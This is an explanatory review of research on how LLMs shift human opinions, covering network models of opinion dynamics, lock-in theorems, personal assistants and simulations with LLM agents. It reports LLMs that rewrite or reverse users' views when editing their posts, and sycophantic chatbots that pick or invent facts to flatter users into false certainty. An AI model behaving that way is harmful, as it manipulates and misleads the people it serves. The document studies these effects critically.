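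Researchers found that every LLM shifted the opinions expressed in users' text on most topics, usually in the same direction. The University of Oxford lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that gained support, and atheism and the death penalty among those that lost it. In one case, a user had written that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly. Llama rewrote this as a proud declaration of support for equality, which raised the text's score on feminism from 0.70 to 0.97.

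Some edits reversed the user's position. One user mocked the idea that ice cracking in summer was alarming and tagged the post as being about a climate hoax. Ministral turned it into an earnest call for climate action. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, reversed 61% of posts against feminism but only 0.4% of posts in favour of it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model in the study, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main analysis because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Results were similar when the reversals were included.

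The bias affects a post's readers in the same way whatever its cause, but there is some evidence that it reflects liberal politics in the LLMs. LLMs that expressed more favourable opinions on a topic when asked directly also tended to push posts further in its favour, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). But Gemma pushed posts in favour of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so part of the bias may be a preference for warm, positive language. This would explain why LLMs spoke well of atheism when asked but edited posts against it. Atheist posts often criticise religion, and a kinder version may read as sympathetic to religion.

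A separate study of essays, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), makes it more plausible that instructions to preserve meaning often fail. It reports that human editors make small, targeted changes, while LLMs asked to edit change the writing throughout. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues used software to score the changes in their own study, and they acknowledge that human readers might judge those changes differently.

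### The invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues placed the LLM between the people in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Each person still averages her original opinion with those of the people she listens to, but she now sees their opinions only after the LLM has transformed them:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

The function f turns the opinion a person holds into the one that others perceive. It can represent an edit to a post or an explanation shown beside it. If f leaves every opinion unchanged, the model is the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

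In the simplest version, f moves every opinion part of the way towards a neutral point, ν, which is the one opinion the LLM leaves as it is:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that remains after the AI edits a post. If m is 0.8 and the neutral point is 0.7, a post at 0.4 comes out at 0.46. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for a neutral point. It found that LLMs exchanging opinions in a network drift back towards an opinion of their own, and that allowing for this drift cut the error in estimating their average opinion by up to 88%. But those LLMs were responding to each other, not editing people's posts.

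With this f in the rule, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of three things. A person with a stubbornness of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.30 to her original opinion, 0.56 to what her friends really think, and 0.14 to the neutral point. This is the same as if everyone had one extra friend whose opinion is always 0.7, whom Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor".

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.4. If the LLM edited everyone's original opinion once and nobody influenced anyone, the average would appear to rise by (1 − m)(ν − 0.4) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is the one-off bias. In the network, the true average rises by only 0.042 in the first round, because people keep some weight on their original opinions. But in the second round they post these higher opinions, and the LLM edits them upwards again. Each round adds 56% of what the round before it added, so the total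 rise goes from 0.042 to 0.066, 0.079 and 0.086, and levels off at about 0.095.

Tsirtsis and colleagues give a formula for the final result:

final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 1.59, and 1.59 × 0.06 is about 0.095. The population that started at 0.4 ends up almost evenly divided. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and everyone has the same total influence on others, as when pairs of friends influence each other equally.

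The multiplier is always smaller than (1 − λ)/λ. Because m is less than 1, the term (1 − λ)(1 − m) in the denominator is positive, and leaving it out makes the fraction larger. The table gives the values for different levels of stubbornness, with everything else as in the example.

| Stubbornness | Multiplier | Ceiling | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 9.00 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 2.33 | 0.095 |
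| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.024 |

A network amplifies the bias only if people are not very stubborn. If they give at least half the weight to their original opinions, the final shift is always smaller than the one-off bias. If moral convictions are as hard to move as some psychologists think, networks may dampen an LLM's bias on moral questions while amplifying it on topics that people care less about.

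A large multiplier can produce a small effect. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the multiplier comes close to its ceiling only when the edits are very light. If m is 0.99, the multiplier is 2.28, but the one-off bias is 0.003, so the final shift is only 0.007. The final shift is much larger, about 0.16, if m is 0.5, even though the multiplier is then only 1.08.

The formula describes how the average opinion shifts, not whether opinions converge. In this model, an LLM can shift the average without bringing opinions any closer together. If the five people from the earlier example have a stubbornness of 0.3 and listen to everyone equally, an LLM that edits their posts raises the average from 0.50 to 0.56, but the standard deviation of their opinions settles at 0.085 with or without it. If each of the five is instead a circle of like-minded friends who give half their attention to each other, the LLM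 reduces the standard deviation, but only from 0.13 to 0.12.

Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the same kind of editing could have a much larger effect on the spread of opinions. Suppose three people are at 0.3 and two are at 0.8, with a threshold of 0.45, so neither group influences the other. If an LLM with a neutral point of 0.5 and an m of 0.6 edits all the posts, the two groups' posts express opinions of 0.38 and 0.68. Each group's posts are now within the other's threshold, and all five people agree on 0.5 after one round. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not study this rule, and they name other rules of influence as a subject for further work.

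### A network of 80,000 users

For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted a curve for each topic to edits made by Gemma 3 12B, because real edits do not follow a straight line. They took the connections from a real Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. Because not everyone uses an LLM to write, they chose some of the users at random as adopters, whose posts the LLM always edited. They gave the users invented opinions, clustered around 0.25 for opponents and 0.75 for supporters, and ran the rule for 100 rounds, with 20 repetitions.

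In one set of simulations on abortion, 40% of users started in favour and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without an LLM, the average opinion stayed on the side against abortion. The more users adopted the LLM, the further the average moved in favour. Across topics, the final average was higher where the LLM's bias was more positive, and networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

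The simulations on abortion found an amplification of up to 8.9 times when comparing a population in which 60% of users were adopters with one that had none. This was the highest value across populations with different levels of stubbornness and different shares of supporters. The shift was larger in less stubborn populations, and largest when opinions started out almost evenly balanced and the LLM favoured the slightly smaller side.

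In the linear case, an amplification of 8.9 would require a stubbornness below about 0.10, even if everyone were an adopter. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the value in the simulations just described, amplification cannot exceed 2.33. The figure of 8.9 therefore probably describes a population with very little attachment to its original opinions. It is not an estimate of what happens on Twitter, where nobody has measured users' stubbornness.

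The ceiling does not strictly apply to the fitted curves, though, because they need not always bring opinions closer together. An LLM that turns a lukewarm post at 0.70 into an enthusiastic one at 0.97 may widen the gap between that post and one at 0.5. In the simulations on Twitter and Google Plus, some individuals' opinions never settled, although the average did. This is indirect evidence that some edits widened gaps, because if every edit had brought opinions closer together, the proof that opinions settle in the linear case would also have covered the fitted curves. Edits that push people away from the middle could also explain why evenly balanced populations moved the most, since a small shift would carry many people past the point where the LLM starts strengthening their new view.

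Simulations based on a stronger LLM might also have produced smaller shifts, because Gemma 3 12B reversed far more posts than GPT-5.6 Luna did on topics such as feminism and climate change.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The rule assumes that readers take an edited post as its author's real opinion. Someone who recognises the style of an LLM might discount the enthusiasm. If the readers in the worked example corrected for half of the LLM's pull, the one-off bias would fall from 0.06 to 0.03, and the final shift from 0.095 to 0.057. The final shift falls by less than half because lighter edits have a higher multiplier. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether readers discount edited posts. Labels might help readers do so, but EU law does not generally require them on ordinary posts edited by an LLM.

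Unlike the adopters in the simulations, real users can also reject an edit. But the rule leaves out any direct effect on the writer, who may come to believe the edited version. Experiments on writing with a biased assistant suggest that this happens, so some of the assumptions overstate the AI's influence and others understate it.

Adoption may not last. LinkedIn withdrew its tool for improving posts after offering it for more than two years. In the worked example, 90% of the final shift occurs in the first four rounds, but nobody knows whether a round corresponds to a day or a year. Two years is more than enough time for that much of the shift if a round is a day, but if a round is a year, almost a third of the final shift would remain.

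Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, people's original opinions never change, so the average drifts back towards where it began once they stop using the LLM. In the example, persistence would be 70% after one round without the LLM, 17% after five and 3% after ten. The rule therefore cannot produce lock-in, however long people used the LLM. Under DeGroot's rule, people have no original opinion to return to. The same LLM would draw everyone all the way to 0.7, and they would stay there after it was gone. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, since a view someone has held for ten years is hard to distinguish from one she started with. Studies that measure people's opinions again some time after they stop using an LLM could show which rule is closer to the truth.

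Tsirtsis and colleagues let stubbornness and adoption vary in an additional set of simulations. People became less stubborn when their friends' opinions differed more from their own original views, and they used the LLM less when their own opinions were further from the middle. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the LLM's bias. It moved further when people with strong opinions were more inclined to write their own posts, which is surprising because fewer posts then go through the LLM.

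Language may also influence opinions more strongly than any averaging rule allows. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compared the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with a network of LLMs that argue in words, and included some biased participants in each. Opinions moved gradually under the rule, while the biased minority had a larger effect among the LLMs. Experiments with people are needed to show whether they behave more like the rule or like the LLMs.

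Finally, an LLM's bias is unlikely to stay constant for 100 rounds. Companies keep updating their LLMs, and a platform can change the bias overnight by rewriting an instruction, as the audit of Grok by Tsirtsis and colleagues illustrates. If new versions leaned in different directions, the shifts would partly cancel out. But a new version may also be trained on posts that an older one edited. The LLM's neutral point would then move with the opinions it had helped change, and a formula with a fixed ν could no longer predict where those opinions would end up.

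## Mathematical models in which the AI learns from its users

An AI's opinion is no longer constant once it depends on what its users think. Training can create this dependence because new models learn from people's posts and their ratings of answers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, point out that developers treat people's expressed preferences as independent evidence, although earlier models have already influenced those preferences. The dependence can also arise without retraining, when a company stores a profile of each user and the AI tailors its answers to that profile.

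A feedback loop like this is not enough to make opinions reinforce themselves. In the earlier example of an LLM that edits posts, people's average opinion starts at 0.4, the LLM's neutral point is 0.7, and each edited post keeps 80% of the original opinion. Suppose that retraining moves the neutral point a fifth of the way towards the average in every round. If people have a stubbornness of 0.3, their average rises to 0.46 and then returns to 0.4, because their original opinions are the only thing that stays fixed. If they have no stubbornness, their average and the neutral point converge, and the more slowly the LLM learns, the closer the final value is to its original neutral point. The final value is 0.55 if the neutral point moves a fifth of the way in each round, and 0.67 if it moves a fiftieth.

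Reinforcement therefore requires a further assumption, and researchers have tried several, including that people count the same evidence twice, that members of a group listen mainly to one another, and that flattery is involved.

### Evidence counted twice

Qiu and colleagues model people who are trying to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of family loans that borrowers repay. In every round, each person sees new noisy evidence. Her private belief is the average of everything she has seen herself, and her confidence in it, measured as one divided by the variance, grows in proportion to the number of observations. She also asks an AI and averages its answer with her private belief to form a combined belief, giving more weight to whichever is held with more confidence. The AI forms its belief in the same way from its users' combined beliefs.

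The user mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence. Suppose she has seen three relatives default and tells the AI her belief. The AI lowers its estimate slightly and tells her the new figure. She takes this as outside confirmation, although it partly reflects the same three defaults. She becomes more confident and reports this to the AI, so those defaults influence its estimate again.

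A table of numbers, the trust matrix, records how much weight each participant gives to another's stated confidence. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other entirely, 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. In the simplest case, the AI gives every user the same weight, a, every user gives the AI the weight u, and users do not consult each other. With N participants (one AI and N − 1 users), confidence follows two rules:

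AI's next confidence = its own evidence + (N − 1) × a × each user's current confidence

user's next confidence = her own evidence + u × the AI's current confidence

One unit of the AI's confidence adds u to each user's confidence in the next round. In the round after that, each user passes a × u back to the AI, which makes (N − 1) × a × u in total. If this product is below 1, every echo is weaker than the one before, and real evidence prevails. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. The condition for lock-in is therefore:

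(N − 1) × a × u > 1

With 100 users and weights of 0.11 each way, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so old confidence grows by 21% every two rounds, or 10% per round. After 100 rounds, one unit of confidence has grown to almost 14,000, though it still rests on the same observation. If the weights were 0.09, the product would be 0.81 and old confidence would fade. Qiu and colleagues simulated the model on both sides of the threshold of 1. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth, and at 1.1 it settled on a false value in all 15 runs.

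Noise in the earliest observations has the most influence on users' final beliefs because those observations have the most time to circulate between the users and the AI. With weights of 0.11, the first ten rounds determine about 61% of the users' final combined belief, however long the process continues. Everything they observe after round 50 determines less than 1%. If borrowers became more honest in round 51, users would go on expecting the old rate of default, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

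The theorem shows that, above the threshold, people hold a false belief after consulting the AI, even though their own experience would have led them to the right answer. The printed version has a notation error, because it refers to the private belief where the proof in the appendix uses the combined belief. A private belief is the average of a person's own observations, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does.

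A belief counts as "false" here if it is not exactly right, so the error can be tiny. In the example, 100 people contribute independent observations in each of the early rounds. If the AI has no evidence of its own, the users' final belief is about as accurate as the average of 2,000 observations, so its typical error is around 2% of the error in a single observation. More users make the threshold easier to cross, but they also make the early average more accurate. The theorem is more worrying when the early users share an error, perhaps because they all read the same misleading report, or when the truth changes later.

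The threshold also looks too easy to cross in a large population. For a chatbot with 100 million users, weights just above 0.0001 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote that people give less weight to others as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. How much this helps depends on how quickly the weights fall. If both are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, the product of the two weights and the number of users stays the same at any size. If they fall faster, larger groups are safer.

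Lock-in depends as much on the weight the AI gives its users' reports as on the weight users give the AI's confidence. In the example, the AI adds up 100 reports at a weight of 0.11 each, for a total of 11. If it averaged them instead, the total could be 1 however many users there were, and lock-in would require users to give the AI's confidence more weight than their own. Training on ratings is probably closer to averaging than adding, since doubling the number of raters does not double a model's confidence in its opinions. For a personal assistant with a single user, lock-in likewise requires the product of the two weights to exceed 1, so either the user or the assistant must give the other's confidence a weight above 1.

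Lock-in can also end if trust falls. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to changing weights, but the extension requires the weights to change slowly and the product to stay above 1. If a scandal cut both weights from 0.11 to 0.09, old confidence would shrink by a tenth in each round and new evidence would eventually prevail. Fact-checking and knowledge that an AI gets from sources other than its users work against lock-in too, and the theorem includes neither. (Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with language models and studied chat logs, which later sections cover.)

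The model needs reinterpreting for moral questions, because nobody can measure how much a sister owes her brother. Users' intuitions about particular cases might serve as the observations, and the theorem would then imply that the first users' intuitions dominate everyone's later ones.

### An AI that pools opinions

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to DeGroot's averaging rule. Each person receives one noisy hint about an unknown number at the start and no evidence afterwards. The best available estimate is the plain average of all the hints. A group that only averages its members' opinions usually settles on a different number, because well-connected people have too much influence. The learning gap is the distance between the group's final shared opinion and that average.

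The AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an aggregator, updates its output in every round:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

Here a(t) is the AI's output and m(t) is a weighted average of people's current opinions, with weights that depend on whose opinions the training data contain. ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person gives some weight to the AI's output and the rest to her friends' opinions. The model shows whose opinions the group converges on. It cannot show whether an AI causes convergence, because everyone agrees in the end with or without the AI.

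Most of the results concern a majority and a minority whose members listen mainly to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large, and people are five times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's hints average 1 and the minority's average 0, so the best estimate is 0.667. Without an AI, the population settles on 0.759, so the learning gap is 0.092. The table shows results from the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues for an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size.

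| Weight people give the AI | Gap without AI | Gap with fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Gap with slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both groups | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.8 in the minority | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.057 |

The AI helps at either speed when both groups use it equally. In the second row, members of the minority have mostly stopped listening to each other, but the majority still talks mainly among itself. A fast AI soon repeats the majority's opinion to the minority, while a slow AI keeps much of its first output, which it computed from the original hints before anyone had talked.

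The main theorem generalises this contrast. Developers cannot know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for a single set of training weights that reduces the gap in every case within a wide range. Such weights exist if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but essentially none exist if it updates faster. Their proof implies that, to stay below the threshold, the AI must keep at least half of its old output in each round. A faster AI does not always do harm, as the first row of the table shows.

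Correcting the gap by reweighting the training data is difficult. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and gets more than 80% of the weight, the AI always widens the gap, and segregation widens it further. Giving the minority more than half the weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, at least when people rely on the AI lightly. It overcorrects in a well-mixed society, while in a very segregated one the groups have too little contact to balance the AI's emphasis on the minority.

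Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones, such as a community newspaper or an AI trained on one community's knowledge. This version has two groups and two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence only about its own topic. A local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local aggregators then improve learning on both topics, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic.

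This result follows largely from the assumption about who knows what. If farmers know about the harvest and nurses know about the hospital, it obviously helps to ask farmers about the harvest. But on a contested moral question, people don't agree on which group has the evidence, and an AI trained on a single community might just repeat that community's view.

In the models so far, people keep gathering or holding their own evidence however good the AI is, but they might instead stop. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) appraises a separate model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people put less effort into learning when an AI gives them good answers. Their learning also adds to a shared stock of knowledge, so when they learn less, that stock shrinks, and a society can get stuck with little of it. Beyond some point, a more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. Peterson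 had earlier described a similar danger as "knowledge collapse", and Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues connect it with their own result, because fast retraining also reduces the diversity of information.

The same could happen to opinions. In the earlier example, 100 people each had an independent error of 10, and the average of their views had an error of about 1. If only 25 of them still worked out their own view and the other 75 repeated their average, the error would double to 2, although a survey would still find 100 people with opinions. How likely this is depends on how strongly effort falls as AI improves, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured this. As partial evidence, it cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. This may not carry over to moral judgement, since people who stop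 answering programming questions may still want to make up their own minds about abortion.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

An assistant with a memory learns from one person rather than from everybody. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model what happens when such an assistant faithfully reflects values that its user is growing out of. They represent a person's values as a position in a 60-dimensional space. A second position represents the values that would best suit current conditions, and it moves as society changes.

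At each step, a person's values change in four ways. She experiments at random, moves closer to her friends' values, learns from experience which values suit current conditions, and is drawn towards her assistant's estimate of her values. The assistant updates this estimate by moving it part of the way towards her current values. Because the assistant learns from her past, its estimate is always slightly out of date.

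Tomašev and colleagues derive how far behind she falls if conditions change steadily in one direction and friends and random experiments play no part:

lag = drift × (influence + AI learning rate) / (AI learning rate × learning weight)

The default settings are a drift of 0.002 per step, a learning weight of 0.05 and an AI learning rate of 0.1. Without any influence from the assistant, the lag is 0.002 × 0.1 / 0.005 = 0.04. With the default influence of 0.1, the lag doubles to 0.08.

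The assistant's picture of the world trails the user's by 0.02, which is the drift divided by the AI learning rate. With an influence of 0.1, the assistant pulls her back by a tenth of that distance, or 0.002, in every step. The world moves ahead by the same amount, so she has to learn twice as much per step to keep pace. In this model people learn faster only when they are further behind, so her lag doubles.

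The lag would be only 0.048 if the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, and 0.24 if it kept the original speed but had an influence of 0.5. But a lag has to be fairly large to matter much. Tomašev and colleagues score how well a person's values serve her, with 1 being a perfect fit. Doubling the lag from 0.04 to 0.08 lowers that score from 0.997 to 0.987. In their simulations, the world also drifts in a random direction at each step, so many of the movements cancel out and the lag from drift would be smaller than the formula suggests.

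Sudden changes make the delay more visible. Tomašev and colleagues moved the best values abruptly and counted the steps until the population regained 90% of its former score. The stronger the assistants' influence, the longer recovery took. After an extreme shock, the population recovered quickly when the influence was 0.1, but when it was 0.5, the population was still far from the new best values 120 steps later, when the simulation ended.

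They call this value lock-in, but under the strict definition it is mostly a delay. For a single user with the default settings, the equations imply that she covers half the distance to the new optimum in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 steps with an assistant whose influence is 0.1, and 80 steps with one whose influence is 0.5. She eventually reaches the optimum in every case, provided that the assistant keeps learning and the world stops changing. Only an assistant that never updated would permanently keep her from reaching it.

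Users may not notice the delay. In the model, people use their assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, whether or not those values still suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap. Under steady drift with the default settings, the gap between a user and her assistant is so small that she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time, however far both lag behind the world.

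Sycophancy strengthens the trust trap by hiding the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them. If that gap is 0.5, she would normally use the assistant 29% of the time, but if flattery hides 80% of the squared gap, she uses it 78% of the time. In the basic model, however, this changes only how many tasks she hands over. For simplicity, Tomašev and colleagues left usage out of the equation for the assistant's influence, so its pull on her values is the same even if she hardly uses it. The trust trap is therefore a plausible account of how her values might change, but the equations do not fully represent it.

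Delays could compound if institutions follow public opinion, an effect Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. They let the best values depend partly on the population's average, since laws and customs change which beliefs are advantageous. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, equal to the learning weight, society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With assistants that have an influence of 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed.

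In this model, any constant influence above zero provably makes the fit worse, because the assistant has no information about the world except what it has learned from its user's past. A real chatbot can also tell the user that the law has changed or what her daughter's generation thinks, which would raise the learning weight. If an influence of 0.1 raised the learning weight from 0.05 to 0.1, the lag would return to 0.04.

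Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that reduce their influence when users fall behind and that update their picture faster. Either adjustment requires someone to know which values suit the times, and in the model this is given. They acknowledge that societies can also move in harmful directions, such as by eroding human rights protections, and that attachment to past values might then protect people.

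In the basic model, if conditions don't change, each assistant's picture of its user eventually becomes accurate, and the assistant stops influencing her. Any remaining loss of diversity comes from friends influencing each other. Assistants do make people more alike in an extended version of the model, where developers give every assistant the same values.

### Flattery and the rational user

Feedback between a person and a chatbot can also occur within a single conversation, without retraining. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines why some people become certain of bizarre ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot. To test whether this requires careless thinking, the paper models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability.

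In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out only 50% sure that they are. In each round, she voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random. A sycophantic chatbot tells her whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may make it up. She believes the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more replies against vaccines than for them, she is over 99% sure that they are dangerous, which counts as a catastrophic spiral.

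Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users very rarely spiralled into certainty about something false. These spirals were significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and they occurred in half of all conversations with a fully sycophantic chatbot. In the other half, the user became just as sure of the truth, with as little reason. The sycophantic chatbot selected its replies only to agree with the user, so whichever opinion the user happened to voice first, the next reply was more likely to support it.

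Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so false information was only part of the cause.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced spirals but did not end them, because it could still select true facts that supported the user's view. If the user doubts vaccines, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports her doubt 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would mention such a fact only 40% of the time. If the chatbot is truthful but fully sycophantic, its replies strengthen her false belief on average once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous. If she starts at 50%, three facts in a row that support her doubt take her past that point.

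Warning users helped as well. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who fully understood how a sycophantic chatbot works and could estimate how sycophantic hers was. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than at baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, she noticed the flattery and stopped learning from the chatbot. A chatbot that flattered warned users with true statements was more effective than one that made things up, probably because selective facts are harder to recognise as flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from leading models were sycophantic, but companies have since replaced those models.

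They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. But she is more vulnerable than real people in one respect, because the chatbot is her only source of information. Someone who doubts vaccines can ask a nurse, and someone quarrelling with her brother will eventually hear his side. People may also give a chatbot's replies much less weight than she does. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, chatbots became more agreeable without setting off a spiral, although the comparison is imperfect because the chatbots began by arguing against the users.

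This model predicts that a population will polarise, and that people who start with identical beliefs and identical chatbots will become certain of opposite things. Qiu and colleagues predict convergence instead, because in their model all users share one AI that learns from everyone. Commercial chatbots learn to some extent both from each user separately and from all users together, and neither model shows which effect would be stronger.

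### How fast an AI should update

The models seem to give contradictory advice about speed. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, offer a useful third case. They follow the average error in what people believe and the error in an AI that retrains on what people believe. Errors die out if:

(1 − verification) × [(1 − AI share) × amplification + AI share × (1 − filtering)] < 1

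Verification is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round. The AI share is the proportion of people's information that comes from AI. Amplification measures how much people and platforms magnify errors as they pass them on, and filtering is the share of the AI's errors that a regulator removes. The condition does not include the speed of retraining.

How quickly the AI replaces what it has learned affects how long errors last. With verification at 0.1, an AI share of 0.3, amplification of 1 and no filtering, errors eventually halve about every 11 rounds if the AI replaces half of what it has learned in each round. If it replaces only a tenth, they halve about every 31 rounds, because the AI keeps repeating mistakes that people have already corrected.

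In Bos and Bosi's model, if errors would die out in a society without AI, they also die out with any amount of AI and no filtering, because the AI's contribution to the bracket in the stability condition is never more than its share. AI can still make these errors larger or longer-lasting. But for such a society, the condition does not support their conclusion that greater use of AI calls for stronger filtering. If people amplify errors so much that society is unstable without AI, replacing some of their talk with AI helps stabilize it.

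| Model | What the AI learns from | Effect of faster updating |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Everyone's current opinions | Makes it harder to find training weights that help in every society |
| Bos and Bosi | The average error in society | Does not decide whether errors die out, though they fade sooner in the example |
| Tomašev and colleagues | One user's values | Shortens the lag and speeds up recovery |

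The disagreement comes from different assumptions about where good information is. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the best evidence arrives at the start and the world never changes. Later opinions then add nothing new except the effects of people and the AI influencing each other, so the AI does better if it retains the early evidence. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the world keeps changing and that the assistant can learn about it only through the user, which makes old information a hindrance.

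Each could be right about a different kind of learning. An AI should probably be quick to learn that a law or a user's circumstances have changed, and slow to adopt opinions that users may have gotten from it. To tell the two apart, a company would need some record of what people think when they have not consulted its AI, and that record becomes harder to collect as more people use chatbots.

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, the AI combines its users' beliefs in every round, and the threshold for lock-in depends only on the number of users and the weights. The model has no separate setting for speed. Less frequent rounds would delay lock-in but not prevent it, unless people used the extra time to gather more evidence.

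### Numbers nobody has measured

Almost every result above depends on quantities that researchers chose rather than measured. Qiu and colleagues' results depend on how much weight users give an AI's confidence and how much weight training gives each user. Acemoglu and colleagues' results depend mainly on how much different groups rely on the same AI and how much of its old output a retrained model keeps. Companies could estimate how much a retrained model keeps by asking successive models the same questions, although other changes between versions would also affect the answers.

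An experiment could test directly for double counting. Researchers could collect participants' opinions, let a chatbot learn from them, and have it report the result. They would tell only half the participants that their own opinions were among those it had learned from. If those participants discounted the chatbot's answer and the others did not, this would support the mechanism that Qiu and colleagues propose and suggest disclosure as an easy remedy. If neither group gave the answer much weight, the product would be more likely to stay below the threshold.

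Experiments with repeated conversations could estimate the influence of a personal assistant, but it is unclear how much time a step represents in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, as it is for a round in the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues. At the default drift, a single value would take 1,000 steps to move from one end of its scale to the other. At the default influence, users trail the world by 40 steps instead of 20, an extra delay of 20 days if a step is a day and 20 years if it is a year.

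## Simulations in which language models play the people

The equations in the last two sections leave out language, so in them a good argument has no more effect on a person than a bad one. Agent-based simulations track many artificial individuals who influence each other, and since 2023 researchers have had LLMs play those individuals.

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure that later studies have adapted. A prompt gives each agent a name, an age, an occupation, a political leaning and an opening belief. At each step, the program picks two agents at random. One writes a short post about the topic, the other writes a reaction to it, and a separate model scores the reaction from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour). The program adds the exchange to both agents' memories, which become part of their next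 prompts. How much one agent changes another's opinion depends on what the LLM writes rather than on an equation, which makes the agents more lifelike but the results harder to explain.

### One hundred agents and an authority

Qiu and colleagues used this method to illustrate their theorem about lock-in. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they all consulted. The agents' opening beliefs came from Reddit, and the four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite others to argue against them. The topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals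 by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, every agent told the authority its belief and asked to learn more. The authority also saw other agents' beliefs (five statements at a time in the paper's transcripts) and replied with its own belief in fewer than ten words. The agent then restated its view in light of the reply. The agent's prompt described the authority as an expert and did not mention that the expert's knowledge came from the agents themselves.

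Qiu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, Grok-3, extracted two opposite stances from the statements to serve as the ends of the scale, and another, GPT-4.1, placed every belief on it. After 200 rounds, opinions on each topic had bunched near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps with an average of about 0.5 and ended around 0.9. The pattern held in eight runs, across topics and with different opening distributions.

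In the transcripts, agents could change their minds easily. One agent began with the belief that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority replied that her decision not to retire reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent, whose prompt gave it "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, concluded that her resilience justified staying. Another agent believed that not retiring had been selfish. The program then presented the same belief, in identical words, as the authority's. The agent took this as "confirmation" and decided that Ginsburg had failed her ideals, which is the double counting that the theorem describes. However, in the log of the consultation, the authority had called the decision a complex balance of duty and resilience, so a software fault may have caused the repetition.

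### The missing comparison

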